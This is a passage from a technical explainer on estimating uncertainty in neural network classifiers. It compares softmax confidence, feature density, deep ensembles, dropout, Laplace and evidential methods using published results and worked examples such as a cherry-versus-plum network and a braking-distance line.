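|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 cm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 cm | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 20 cm | 0.9999 | 0.000006 | 0.50 |

Up to 6 cm, $h_2$ is zero and the two networks give identical outputs, so no training example favours one over the other. At 20 cm, the size of a melon, the first network assigns almost all the probability to plum and the second assigns almost all of it to cherry, though both calculations are correct given the networks' weights. A developer who had trained only the first network would see a confidence of 0.9999 and no sign that an equally good fit gives the opposite answer. A penalty on large weights during training might favour the first network, but that preference would come from the developer's choice of penalty rather than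 the training data.

### Scaling an input up

The first network's rising confidence is typical of ReLU networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings almost any ReLU network arbitrarily close to certainty.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and that inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The fruit network has three regions: below 2 cm, between 2 and 6 cm, and above 6 cm. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and enter it again later. Since there are only finitely many, the line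 must eventually stay in one region for good. From then on, the gap between the highest logit and that of any other class $k$ is

$$z_{\text{top}}(\alpha x)-z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha s_k+b_k,\qquad s_k>0,$$

where $s_k$ and $b_k$ are constants. The confidence is $1/(1+\sum_k e^{-(\alpha s_k+b_k)})$, which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. For the first fruit network, the gap above 6 cm is $x/2-1$, so confidence passes 99.9% at about 16 cm.

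The theorem requires that no two classes have logits with the same slopes within a region. The fruit networks break this condition below 2 cm, where both logits are flat, so they would give a pea and a grain of sand the same 0.88 probability of being a cherry. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks the condition unless its output is constant. The theorem also applies to networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling, which were the standard parts of image classifiers.

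Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem. With a temperature of 2, the first network's confidence in its melon-sized plum drops from 0.9999 to 0.989, but it returns to 0.9999 at 38 cm. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence. Softmax doesn't cause this overconfidence by itself. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which use softmax too but whose units respond only to inputs near a training example, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

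### What changes with real images

A pixel's brightness has a minimum and a maximum, usually coded as 0 and 1, so you can't scale up an image's pixel values indefinitely and still have a valid image. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images for this reason.

One experiment tested how well limiting pixel values to the valid range protects against misplaced confidence. Images of random noise were each scaled up until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Every value above 1 was then cut back to 1 to make the images valid again. Confidence stayed above 95% for 98.7% to 99.9% of them, depending on the dataset, so a network can be nearly certain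 about a valid but meaningless image. However, these images are unusual. After scaling by 8.1, about 88% of the values in a noise image are at the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with coloured specks. The experiment also searched for high confidence before cutting the values back.

Without such a search, the networks were less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, though often still too confident. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise, though neither the house numbers nor the noise belonged to any of its ten classes.

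A different training method can reduce this overconfidence on some unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised the network for being confident about them, or about slightly altered versions chosen to make it as confident as possible. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, and its error rate on ordinary test pictures didn't increase. But the method did little for pictures from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training pictures, and average confidence on them stayed at 0.76.

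### Networks that disagree about their own certainty

The two fruit networks are equally confident about the melon, but real networks can also differ in confidence on the same input. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five networks on a one-variable problem. Each network's own entropy was reliably high only where the classes overlapped in the training data. At inputs outside the training data, it was high for some networks and low for others. If a developer trains only one network, its entropy at such an input depends partly on its random starting weights.

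Mukhoti and colleagues also use the entropy split to show that if two inputs have the same total uncertainty, the one with higher mutual information must have lower average member entropy. At least one network must therefore be more certain about the input on which the ensemble disagrees more. In the fruit example, the average probability of a plum is 0.50 at both 4 cm and 20 cm, so total uncertainty is 1 bit at each size. That uncertainty comes entirely from the entropy of the individual networks at 4 cm and almost entirely from their disagreement at 20 cm, so each network is far more certain about the melon than about the borderline fruit.

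The result depends on the two inputs having similar total uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues state this condition in their formal proposition but omit it from their prose explanation, which is therefore too strong. For example, suppose two networks both give a class a probability of 0.99 for one input, and give it 0.9 and 0.3 for another. They disagree only on the second input, but both are also less certain about it, so either network's entropy would rank the two inputs correctly. How often a single network's entropy fails to do this is an empirical question.

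### Ambiguous digits and clothing

Ambiguous inputs make the problem easier to see because they give a network a legitimate reason for low confidence. Standard image collections contain few of them, so Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. Half of it is ordinary MNIST, and the other half is artificial digits, each made by blending two real ones and given several labels. They trained three networks on this mixture and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The softmax entropies for clothing overlapped heavily with those for ambiguous digits, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the clothing would also have rejected many digits.

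Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that softmax entropy can't be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Softmax entropy ranked unfamiliar images (clothing) above familiar ones (digits) with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84, or about 83 to 84% of the time. Half of the digits were ordinary and half were ambiguous. Even if entropy ranked clothing above every ordinary digit, it must have ranked clothing above an ambiguous digit at least about two thirds of the time, which is poor but better than guessing.

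The study compared entropy with feature density, which estimates epistemic uncertainty from the network's internal features. Feature density had an AUROC of 0.999 in a ResNet trained with spectral normalisation, a constraint that stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. In two older designs without this constraint, its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.71, and the 0.71 was lower than the AUROC of entropy in the same network.

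Confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity wastes labels when developers use uncertainty to choose which images to label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started networks on 20 labelled digits and used each method to choose five more at a time from a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. With softmax entropy, accuracy never rose above about 50%. With feature density, it reached 70% after 240 labels. When the pool contained only ordinary digits, entropy did better but still needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 160 for density and 155 for the mutual information of three networks.

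### Detection on standard datasets

On more conventional tests, the differences are smaller. The table gives AUROCs from Mukhoti and colleagues for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The ensembles had five networks in the first three rows and three networks in the last row.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy, one network | Total entropy, ensemble | Mutual information, ensemble | Feature density, one network |
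|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.555 | 0.594 |

At telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, an ensemble's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.944 for a single network's entropy. That halves the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, from 5.6% to 2.8%. But the ensemble's total entropy did slightly better than its mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute such results to clean datasets. If hardly any familiar images are ambiguous, high total uncertainty nearly always means that an image is unfamiliar, so removing the aleatoric part helps little.

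When the training data was CIFAR-100, mutual information was no better than one network's softmax entropy at detecting house numbers. The training method mattered more here than the number of networks. A single network trained with spectral normalisation scored 0.854 using softmax entropy alone, compared with 0.795 for five networks trained without it.

ImageNet-O contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. It includes only those that a ResNet-50 confidently put in one of these classes. As expected from this selection, softmax entropy does no better than chance on it. Disagreement between three networks helped only a little, which suggests that many of the same photographs mislead separately trained networks.

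### The case for softmax confidence

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, collected published results and found that softmax confidence usually gets an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 on tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A score with no information about unfamiliarity would get about 0.5. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Exceptions include Dirty-MNIST and a test of telling digits from clothing after training on clothing, where a purpose-built method raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.96.

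These gains are more valuable than they look because the scores are already close to the maximum. An increase from 0.95 to 0.97 removes two-fifths of the misordered pairs. Still, the baseline is much better than one would expect from the usual criticism of softmax, and Pearce and colleagues offer two mechanisms that could explain this.

The first is the arrangement of the classes in the network's last layer. This layer has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and it compares these vectors with the input's features $z$. The logit is

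$$z_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. Pearce and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the training loss is lowest when the class vectors have equal lengths and point as far away from each other as possible. Three classes then lie 120 degrees apart. The last layers of real trained networks came reasonably close to this pattern, although related classes such as dog breeds were somewhat closer together. Even spacing leaves wide areas of low confidence between the classes, where unfamiliar inputs can fall.

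To test whether the arrangement of class vectors matters, they fixed the vectors of a small network in several patterns and trained the rest of it on three digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% with every pattern, but the network detected clothing well only when the vectors were fixed in the evenly spaced pattern or learned during training.

The second mechanism is filtering. Training makes the later layers respond to the features that distinguish the training classes and discard most other information. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, so $z$ tends to be shorter, and it has them in unusual combinations, so $z$ tends to point between the class vectors. Both changes reduce confidence. For example, take three evenly spaced class vectors of length 1:

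| Features | Length of $z$ | Angle to the nearest class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and typical | 6 | 0° | 0.9998 |
| Strong but in an unusual combination | 6 | 40° | 0.97 |
| Weak but typical | 2 | 0° | 0.91 |
| Weak and in an unusual combination | 2 | 40° | 0.75 |

A shorter $z$ has the same effect as a higher temperature, except that the amount varies between images, so filtering can change how inputs rank by confidence. A single temperature for all inputs mostly can't.

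Pearce and colleagues looked for filtering by training a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9×9 black-and-white pixels, then giving it over 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently as each digit were noisy but had recognisable parts of that digit. Filtering was stronger in deeper networks.

On this account, examples like the fruit network are misleading because they are so simple. A network whose only input is a diameter has no features to extract, and the obvious way to make that input unusual is to increase it. Pearce and colleagues don't dispute the theorem about scaling, but they doubt that it describes the unfamiliar images a classifier is likely to receive. It isn't clear that a very bright 3 should count as unfamiliar. Their defence covers only images that nobody has chosen or altered to mislead the network, so the high confidence on clipped noise doesn't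 contradict it.

### Where the two sides still differ

Mukhoti and colleagues reply, correctly, that feature density also beats softmax confidence in the experiments of their critics, Pearce and colleagues. Pearce and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. The average AUROC was 0.884 for softmax entropy and 0.926 for density. This may overstate density's advantage somewhat, because Pearce and colleagues tuned the density estimate to get the best AUROC. But Mukhoti and colleagues fitted their density estimate without unfamiliar images, and it also did better than softmax entropy.

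In the same experiment, Pearce and colleagues attribute 0.042 of confidence's shortfall from a perfect score to the softmax layer, which gives high confidence to some unusual features and low confidence to familiar but ambiguous images. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to feature overlap, where the network maps a familiar and an unfamiliar image to nearly the same features. For example, a network trained on clothing that included ankle boots mapped digits to the features of boots and confidently classified them as boots. No score that uses only the final features can correct this. The split is approximate because it counts any weakness in the density estimate as overlap.

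Feature overlap almost disappeared in networks with broader training. Pearce and colleagues took an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on each of five small collections: satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. When the other four collections served as unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 0.995 for softmax entropy and 1.000 for density. A network with more varied features is less likely to confuse an unfamiliar image with a familiar one. But the task was also easy, since satellite images look nothing like pets, and ImageNet already contains many pictures of animals. These results don't show how well a large pretrained network would handle unfamiliar images that closely resemble its own classes.

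Pearce and colleagues regard the two papers as complementary and attribute the contradictions mostly to strong wording and different tasks, which seems right. Softmax confidence usually does fall on unfamiliar images, so it is false that it doesn't reflect epistemic uncertainty at all. But it reflects that uncertainty incompletely. It doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, and it can be close to 100% for inputs on which the training data hardly constrain the answer. This incompleteness is enough to meet the first condition of the MIT claim, at least for unfamiliar images. Whether the missing information would also help identify mistakes on familiar images is a separate question.

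The weaker point supports adding a second score more than adding a second model. Feature density comes from the same network as the softmax probabilities, and it often detected unfamiliar images as well as an ensemble did. Using several networks may not help much with feature overlap, because they may all learn to discard the same details and mistake a digit for an ankle boot.

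## How model uncertainty is estimated, and how the estimates fail

Nobody can compute the exact average over all plausible weights for a network with millions of weights, so researchers approximate it or replace it with something that takes less computation. The table compares five common methods.

| Method | Networks to train | Runs per input | What the uncertainty score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
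| Deep ensemble | usually 5 or more | one per network | Disagreement between networks trained from different random starts |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 20, for example | Disagreement between copies of one network with different units switched off |
| Laplace approximation | 1 | one per sampled set of weights | Disagreement between variations around one network's weights |
| Feature density | 1 | 1 | How unusual the input's features are compared with those of training examples |
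| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | A spread of probabilities that the network outputs directly |

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights. Developers train several networks with the same architecture on all the data, giving each network different random starting weights and a different random data order. They then run a new input through every network and average the predicted probabilities. With the default of five networks, training and prediction each take about five times as much computation as with one, though the networks can train in parallel.

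An older way to make models differ is to train each on its own random resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this hurt performance. A deep ensemble therefore uses the same architecture, training data and training settings for every member, and varies only the starting weights and the order of the data.

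This can make the networks agree where the training data don't determine the answer. In the network that sorts cherries from plums, the logit for plum is $h_1-a\,h_2$, and $h_2$ is zero for every fruit in the training data, so training never changes $a$ from its starting value. If developers draw the starting values between −0.1 and 0.1, every network gives a 20 cm melon a plum logit of at least 16.6, against 2 for cherry, and so a probability of being a plum close to 1. If the range is −2 to 2, about a fifth of the networks classify the melon as a cherry. The amount of disagreement about the melon therefore depends on the range the developers chose.

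How much does an ensemble miss by using only one dataset? Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, made $B$ versions of a training set by randomly reweighting its examples, and trained $B$ networks with different random seeds on each version. Let $p_{b,s}$ be the prediction of the network trained on version $b$ with seed $s$, let $\bar p_b$ be the average prediction for version $b$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of all the predictions. The mutual information then splits into two parts:

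$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1B\sum_b H(\bar p_b)}_{\text{from the data}}+\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_b\Big(H(\bar p_b)-\frac1B\sum_s H(p_{b,s})\Big)}_{\text{from training randomness}}$$

They compared both parts with the mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble on four tasks, including one with 900 skin-lesion images and one with 120,000 news articles. The ratios below are slopes of fitted lines.

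| Task | Data part ÷ randomness part | Deep ensemble's mutual information ÷ randomness part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble with randomness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The deep ensemble closely matches the part due to training randomness, which makes up roughly two thirds to four fifths of the total. The ImageNet ratio of 0.50 probably overstates the part due to data, because averaging over only four networks leaves some training randomness in the result.

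Jain and Bates also proved that their resampling estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows. They offer this result as an explanation of why deep ensembles work. But the proof requires that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities and that the data can identify that setting. They concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

Their result also makes "epistemic" a slightly awkward term. They suggest that a developer who wants to reduce uncertainty may do better to train a bigger ensemble than to collect more data. If so, averaging can remove much of the uncertainty that a deep ensemble measures without adding any information about the input.

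Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, likewise found that deep ensembles miss the variation that comes from which dataset the networks are trained on. They used a simulated problem, which let them draw 20 new datasets from the true distribution, and trained ten networks on each. An ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset underestimated the variation among all these networks. Ensembles trained on resampled data also underestimated it, though resampling is supposed to imitate drawing new datasets.

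### Dropout and the Laplace approximation

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off after training. In Gal and Ghahramani's method, they leave it on, run the same input many times with different units missing, and compare the outputs. Training takes no more computation than for an ordinary network with dropout, but prediction with 20 runs per input takes 20 times as much.

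The copies of a network that dropout produces share one set of trained weights, so they can't represent a very different solution that training from another starting point might have reached. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when developers set the dropout rate by hand. Suppose two networks end up with identical weights, one after training on 100 examples and the other after 100,000. Dropout at the same rate gives both the same spread of outputs, though the weights learned from 100 examples should be far more uncertain. In practice the data have some influence on the spread, because they help determine the weights.

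The Laplace approximation measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their trained values $\hat w$. Near $\hat w$, the logarithm of the weights' probability given the data is approximately

$$\log p(w\mid D)\approx \log p(\hat w\mid D)-\tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^{\top}A\,(w-\hat w),$$

where the matrix $A$ describes the curvature. This is the formula for a normal distribution with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. Developers draw sets of weights from it and compare their predictions. If changing a weight quickly spoils the fit, the curvature is high and the draws stay close to the trained value. If a weight hardly affects the fit, the draws spread widely.

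This works well for the melon. The training data don't constrain $a$, so its spread comes entirely from the prior, the distribution the developer assumed before training. If the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, about one draw in eight gives "cherry". The developer's assumption again determines how much the draws disagree, but here the assumption is explicit.

With 10 million weights, $A$ has 100 trillion entries, so developers have to simplify it. Even an exact $A$ describes only the area around one solution. Jiménez and colleagues criticize the Laplace approximation, and related methods that fit a simple distribution to the weights, for this limitation. If a distant set of weights fits the data equally well, these methods leave its predictions out of the comparison.

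### Density in feature space

Feature density doesn't compare models. In the version by Mukhoti and colleagues, developers first train one classifier, then run the training data through it and record the features that enter its last layer. For each class $k$ they compute the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of these features. The density for a new input with features $z$ is

$$q(z)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

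where $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples in class $k$ and $\mathcal N$ is the normal density. A low $q(z)$ means that the input's features are unlike those of any class. As Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, point out, the predictions themselves are still ordinary softmax probabilities.

The method fails when the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. For example, Pearce and colleagues' clothing classifier treated digits as ankle boots.

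To prevent feature collapse, Mukhoti and colleagues want distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with features $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$, they ask that

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\; K_U\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

where $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. Spectral normalisation enforces the upper limit by restricting how much each layer can stretch distances. It can also help with the lower limit in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input $z$ to its output $g(z)$. If $g$ shrinks every distance to at most half, the sum $z+g(z)$ keeps at least half of the original distance.

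The guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten such layers it ensures only that about a thousandth of the original distance remains. It also applies to pixel distances between images, which can be small even when the images have quite different contents. The experiments with spectral normalisation are therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

Distance-based methods can also confuse ambiguity with unfamiliarity. DUQ, for example, gives an input a score for each class that decays exponentially with the input's distance from the class centre. Suppose the score is $e^{-d^2/2}$ and two class centres are 4 units apart. An ambiguous input halfway between them scores 0.14 for each class. An unfamiliar input 2 units from its nearest class centre also scores 0.14 for that class. Mukhoti and colleagues avoid this confusion by using softmax entropy to measure ambiguity, because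 the densities of ordinary and ambiguous digits overlap.

### Evidential networks

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability per class, whereas an evidential network outputs a distribution over the possible values of those probabilities. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. The predicted probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means a narrower distribution. With two classes, the parameters (2, 2) and (200, 200) both predict 0.5, but the plausible range is about 0.1 to 0.9 for (2, 2) and about 0.45 to 0.55 for (200, 200).

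Ideally, a single network would estimate epistemic uncertainty in one run per input, but it is difficult to train a network to do this. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a network can learn from labels how often each class occurs, but the data contain no examples of how uncertain it should be about those frequencies.

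Several proposals train the network on an ordinary loss, averaged over the distribution that it outputs. Take a coin that may be biased, with $y=1$ for heads and $y=0$ for tails, and let $\theta$ be the uncertain probability of heads, with mean $\bar\theta$. For squared error, the average loss on one toss is

$$\mathbb E[(\theta-y)^2]=(\bar\theta-y)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The spread of $\theta$ only adds to the loss, so the network can always lower its loss by reducing the spread. After three heads in four tosses, the parameters (3, 1) give an average loss of 0.225, and (300, 100) give 0.188. The lowest possible loss, 0.1875, requires complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.75. The result would be the same after 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues make this argument for convex losses in general, including the usual ones for training classifiers.

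The usual defence is a penalty that pulls the output towards a wide distribution. Bengs and colleagues note that the right penalty reproduces Bayesian updating exactly. A penalty with a fixed weight per example does not. In the coin example, suppose developers use the logarithmic loss and add, for each toss, 0.01 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. If three quarters of the tosses are heads, the best parameters are (76, 26) regardless of the number of tosses.

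| Tosses | Standard deviation of $\theta$, Bayesian updating from a uniform prior | Standard deviation of $\theta$, evidential training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 4 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 3,000 heads in 4,000 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

The evidential spread depends on the size of the penalty and is the same for 4 tosses as for 4,000. Jiménez and colleagues cite later analyses that similarly conclude that the penalty largely controls the estimates from evidential methods, so the estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. The training loss gives little reason to expect them to rank inputs well, though they still could, and real networks receive varied inputs rather than one coin.

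### More data, larger networks

Epistemic uncertainty has no true value to check against, but researchers can test whether an estimate changes in the right direction. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, expect it to fall when a model gets more training data. They also expect it to rise with the size of the model, since a more flexible model has more ways to fit the same data. In Bayesian linear regression with $p$ uncorrelated predictors, $n$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the average epistemic variance is

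$$\frac{p}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}.$$

If both variances are 1, ten predictors and 99 examples give 0.10. With 199 examples the value falls to 0.05, and with 20 predictors and 99 examples it is 0.20.

For neural networks, the expectation about data has better support than the expectation about model size. Fellaji and colleagues prove that if the Bayesian calculation is exact, new data can't increase mutual information on average, though a single surprising example can. Their result about size compares a model with an average over smaller models, and they concede that we can infer little from it about any particular pair of models.

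They tested both expectations on small networks that classified MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures. The two hidden layers ranged from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024, and the training data ranged from 0.5% of the available images to all of them. The table shows the share of steps to a larger dataset or a smaller network at which average mutual information on test images fell as expected.

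| Method | More data: MNIST | More data: SVHN | More data: CIFAR-10 | Smaller network: MNIST | Smaller network: SVHN | Smaller network: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Evidential network | 92% | 88% | 92% | 6% | 15% | 6% |
| Conflictual ensemble (the proposed repair) | 100% | 97% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

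A score unrelated to network size would change in the expected direction about half the time as the size changed. The estimates from the three standard methods did so in at most 17% of steps, so they systematically moved in the wrong direction. With more data, the estimates mostly changed in the right direction, but those from the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 did so in fewer than half of the steps.

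Fellaji and colleagues blame poor approximation of the distribution over weights, which they argue is the only possible cause of the failures with more data, because exact Bayesian mutual information would fall on average as data is added. That claim is too strong, because their theorem averages over new examples drawn from the model's own predictions, and real data can differ from those if the model is misspecified. They don't claim to explain why the estimates shrink as networks grow.

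Their repair is to make the networks disagree on purpose. In a conflictual ensemble each network has a favourite class $c$, and its loss on an example with input $x$ and label $y$ is

$$-\log p(y\mid x)-0.05\,\log p(c\mid x).$$

The repair gives each network in the ensemble its own favourite class, which is like adding one false example of that class for every twenty real ones. With little data, each network leans towards its favourite, which keeps mutual information high. As the data grows, the real labels gradually outweigh the false ones. The repair nearly always satisfied both expectations without losing accuracy, but it was no better than a plain ensemble at finding errors.

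However, the number of false examples grows with the number of real ones, so their influence never disappears. Even with unlimited data and an input whose label is certain, a network with a different favourite class gives the correct class a probability of only $1/1.05\approx 0.95$. Ten such networks with ten different favourites have a mutual information of about 0.14 bits, though it should be zero. The repair moves the estimate in the right direction, but the estimate's size depends partly on the developer's choice of 0.05.

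### Why large networks may agree more

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for the shrinking estimates. Suppose several deep ensembles are each treated as a single model. As each ensemble gets more members, its average prediction approaches the average over all networks that the training procedure could produce. That average is the same for every ensemble, so their predictions converge. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

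For example, suppose that half of all the networks trained on some dataset would give class A a probability of 0.99 for a certain input, and the other half 0.01. The mutual information computed across individual networks is 0.92 bits. If we average the networks' predictions in groups of 16, most groups give a probability fairly close to 0.5, and the mutual information computed across groups is only about 0.04 bits. The other 0.88 bits come from disagreement between networks in the same group.

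The groups in this example agree, but they aren't confident. Total uncertainty is still 1 bit, and only its division into epistemic and aleatoric parts has changed. If large models behaved like such groups, disagreement between them would be a poor guide to their epistemic uncertainty, but each model's confidence would be low enough to serve as a warning. This kind of collapse therefore makes mutual information less useful as a measure, but doesn't by itself produce confident errors.

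Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of equal size, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups got larger, mutual information on images of house numbers fell, and it became a somewhat worse guide to which images were unfamiliar. Part of this decline may have occurred because there were fewer groups to compare. In a simpler regression test, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten and increased their size from 1 to 64, and the uncertainty still collapsed.

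Kirsch also hypothesizes, more ambitiously, that one large network already works like an ensemble inside, because its wide layers add up the outputs of many units. He points to a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, under suitable conditions, training leads to the same predictions from any random start, though he calls the connection speculative. When he made small MNIST networks wider, accuracy was stable and the mutual information of ten-network ensembles, which measures disagreement among the networks, fell. Yet the score became slightly better at telling digits from clothing, so less disagreement doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. Kirsch says related experiments on CIFAR-10 did find clearly worse detection in larger networks.

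Kirsch also searched a wide network trained on MNIST for ten smaller networks that classified well but used different weights. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained wide networks. This suggests that the wide network may contain an ensemble, but the search rewarded variety, so it may have created disagreement that has no role in the original network. The original network's softmax entropy also detected images of clothing better than the total entropy of the ten extracted networks did.

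In large image classifiers, Kirsch removed the layer that averages over regions of the picture and treated each region's prediction as an ensemble member. The results were mixed, and it isn't clear that disagreement between regions reflects uncertainty about the model, because the regions show different things. Kirsch acknowledges that none of this proves his hypothesis.

### When every available model is wrong

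If every model in the family is misspecified, more data or a better approximation cannot fix the estimate. Suppose an engineer predicts a car's braking distance from its speed $v$ in km/h. The true average distance in metres is $(v/10)^2/2$, and individual stops vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The engineer has measurements spread evenly between 20 and 80 km/h, but considers only straight lines. With plenty of data, the best-fitting line is $0.5v-11$.

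| Measurements | Uncertainty about the line at 50 km/h | Actual error at 50 km/h | Uncertainty about the line at 120 km/h | Actual error at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 m | about 1.5 m | 2.0 m | about 23 m |
| 2,500 | 0.05 m | 1.5 m | 0.2 m | 23 m |
| 250,000 | 0.005 m | 1.5 m | 0.02 m | 23 m |

At 120 km/h the line predicts 49 metres, but the car needs 72 metres to stop. The uncertainty columns are ordinary standard errors, which the Laplace approximation would reproduce here. A deep ensemble would do worse. Squared error has a single minimum for straight lines, so every random start would lead to the same line and the ensemble's members would show no disagreement. A density estimate would flag 120 km/h as unfamiliar but not 50 km/h, where the line is also wrong.

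The measurements scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2.4 metres, because the curve's departures from the line add to the real variation of 2 metres. An engineer who assumed that the line was right would treat all of this scatter as noise. The aleatoric estimate would then be too high, and the epistemic estimate would leave out the bias.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that an ensemble can be more flexible than any of its members, so it may do better than Bayesian averaging when the truth lies outside the model family. For instance, an average of simple decision trees can have more steps than any one tree, although an average of straight lines is still a straight line. They also warn that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be robust if the model is misspecified and the inputs change.

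Large neural networks can in principle approximate almost any function, but Jiménez and colleagues argue that they still have this problem because developers have to train them on limited data and discourage overly complicated solutions. This can leave a systematic error even when a suitable set of weights exists. A model's expected error, averaged over possible datasets and random seeds, consists of noise, bias and variance, where bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Comparing predictions can reveal variance but not bias, because measuring bias requires knowing the truth.

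They illustrated this with a simulated curve that wiggles rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. Their deep ensemble failed to follow the wiggles. It reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty on the left, which is the reverse of what it should have reported. They found the same pattern on a real dataset. (One formula in their explanation seems to count the noise twice, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

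Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be reduced. This is sensible for deep ensembles, whose estimates leave out both bias and the variation that comes from the data. It is less safe for evidential networks and conflictual ensembles, where a penalty chosen by the developer can keep the estimate high even when there are enough data to determine the answer.

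They also advise developers to check for bias separately, using labelled examples kept out of training. A related method trains a second model to predict the first one's errors on such examples. This method can detect bias that all members of an ensemble share, but it needs extra labels and another model.

The engineer could also fit a different kind of model, such as a parabola, to the same measurements. The parabola would predict about 72 metres at 120 km/h. The two forecasts would differ by 23 metres, so at least one of them would have to be wrong. The line and the parabola would still share any error that came from measuring only on dry roads.

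## When disagreement between models indicates an error

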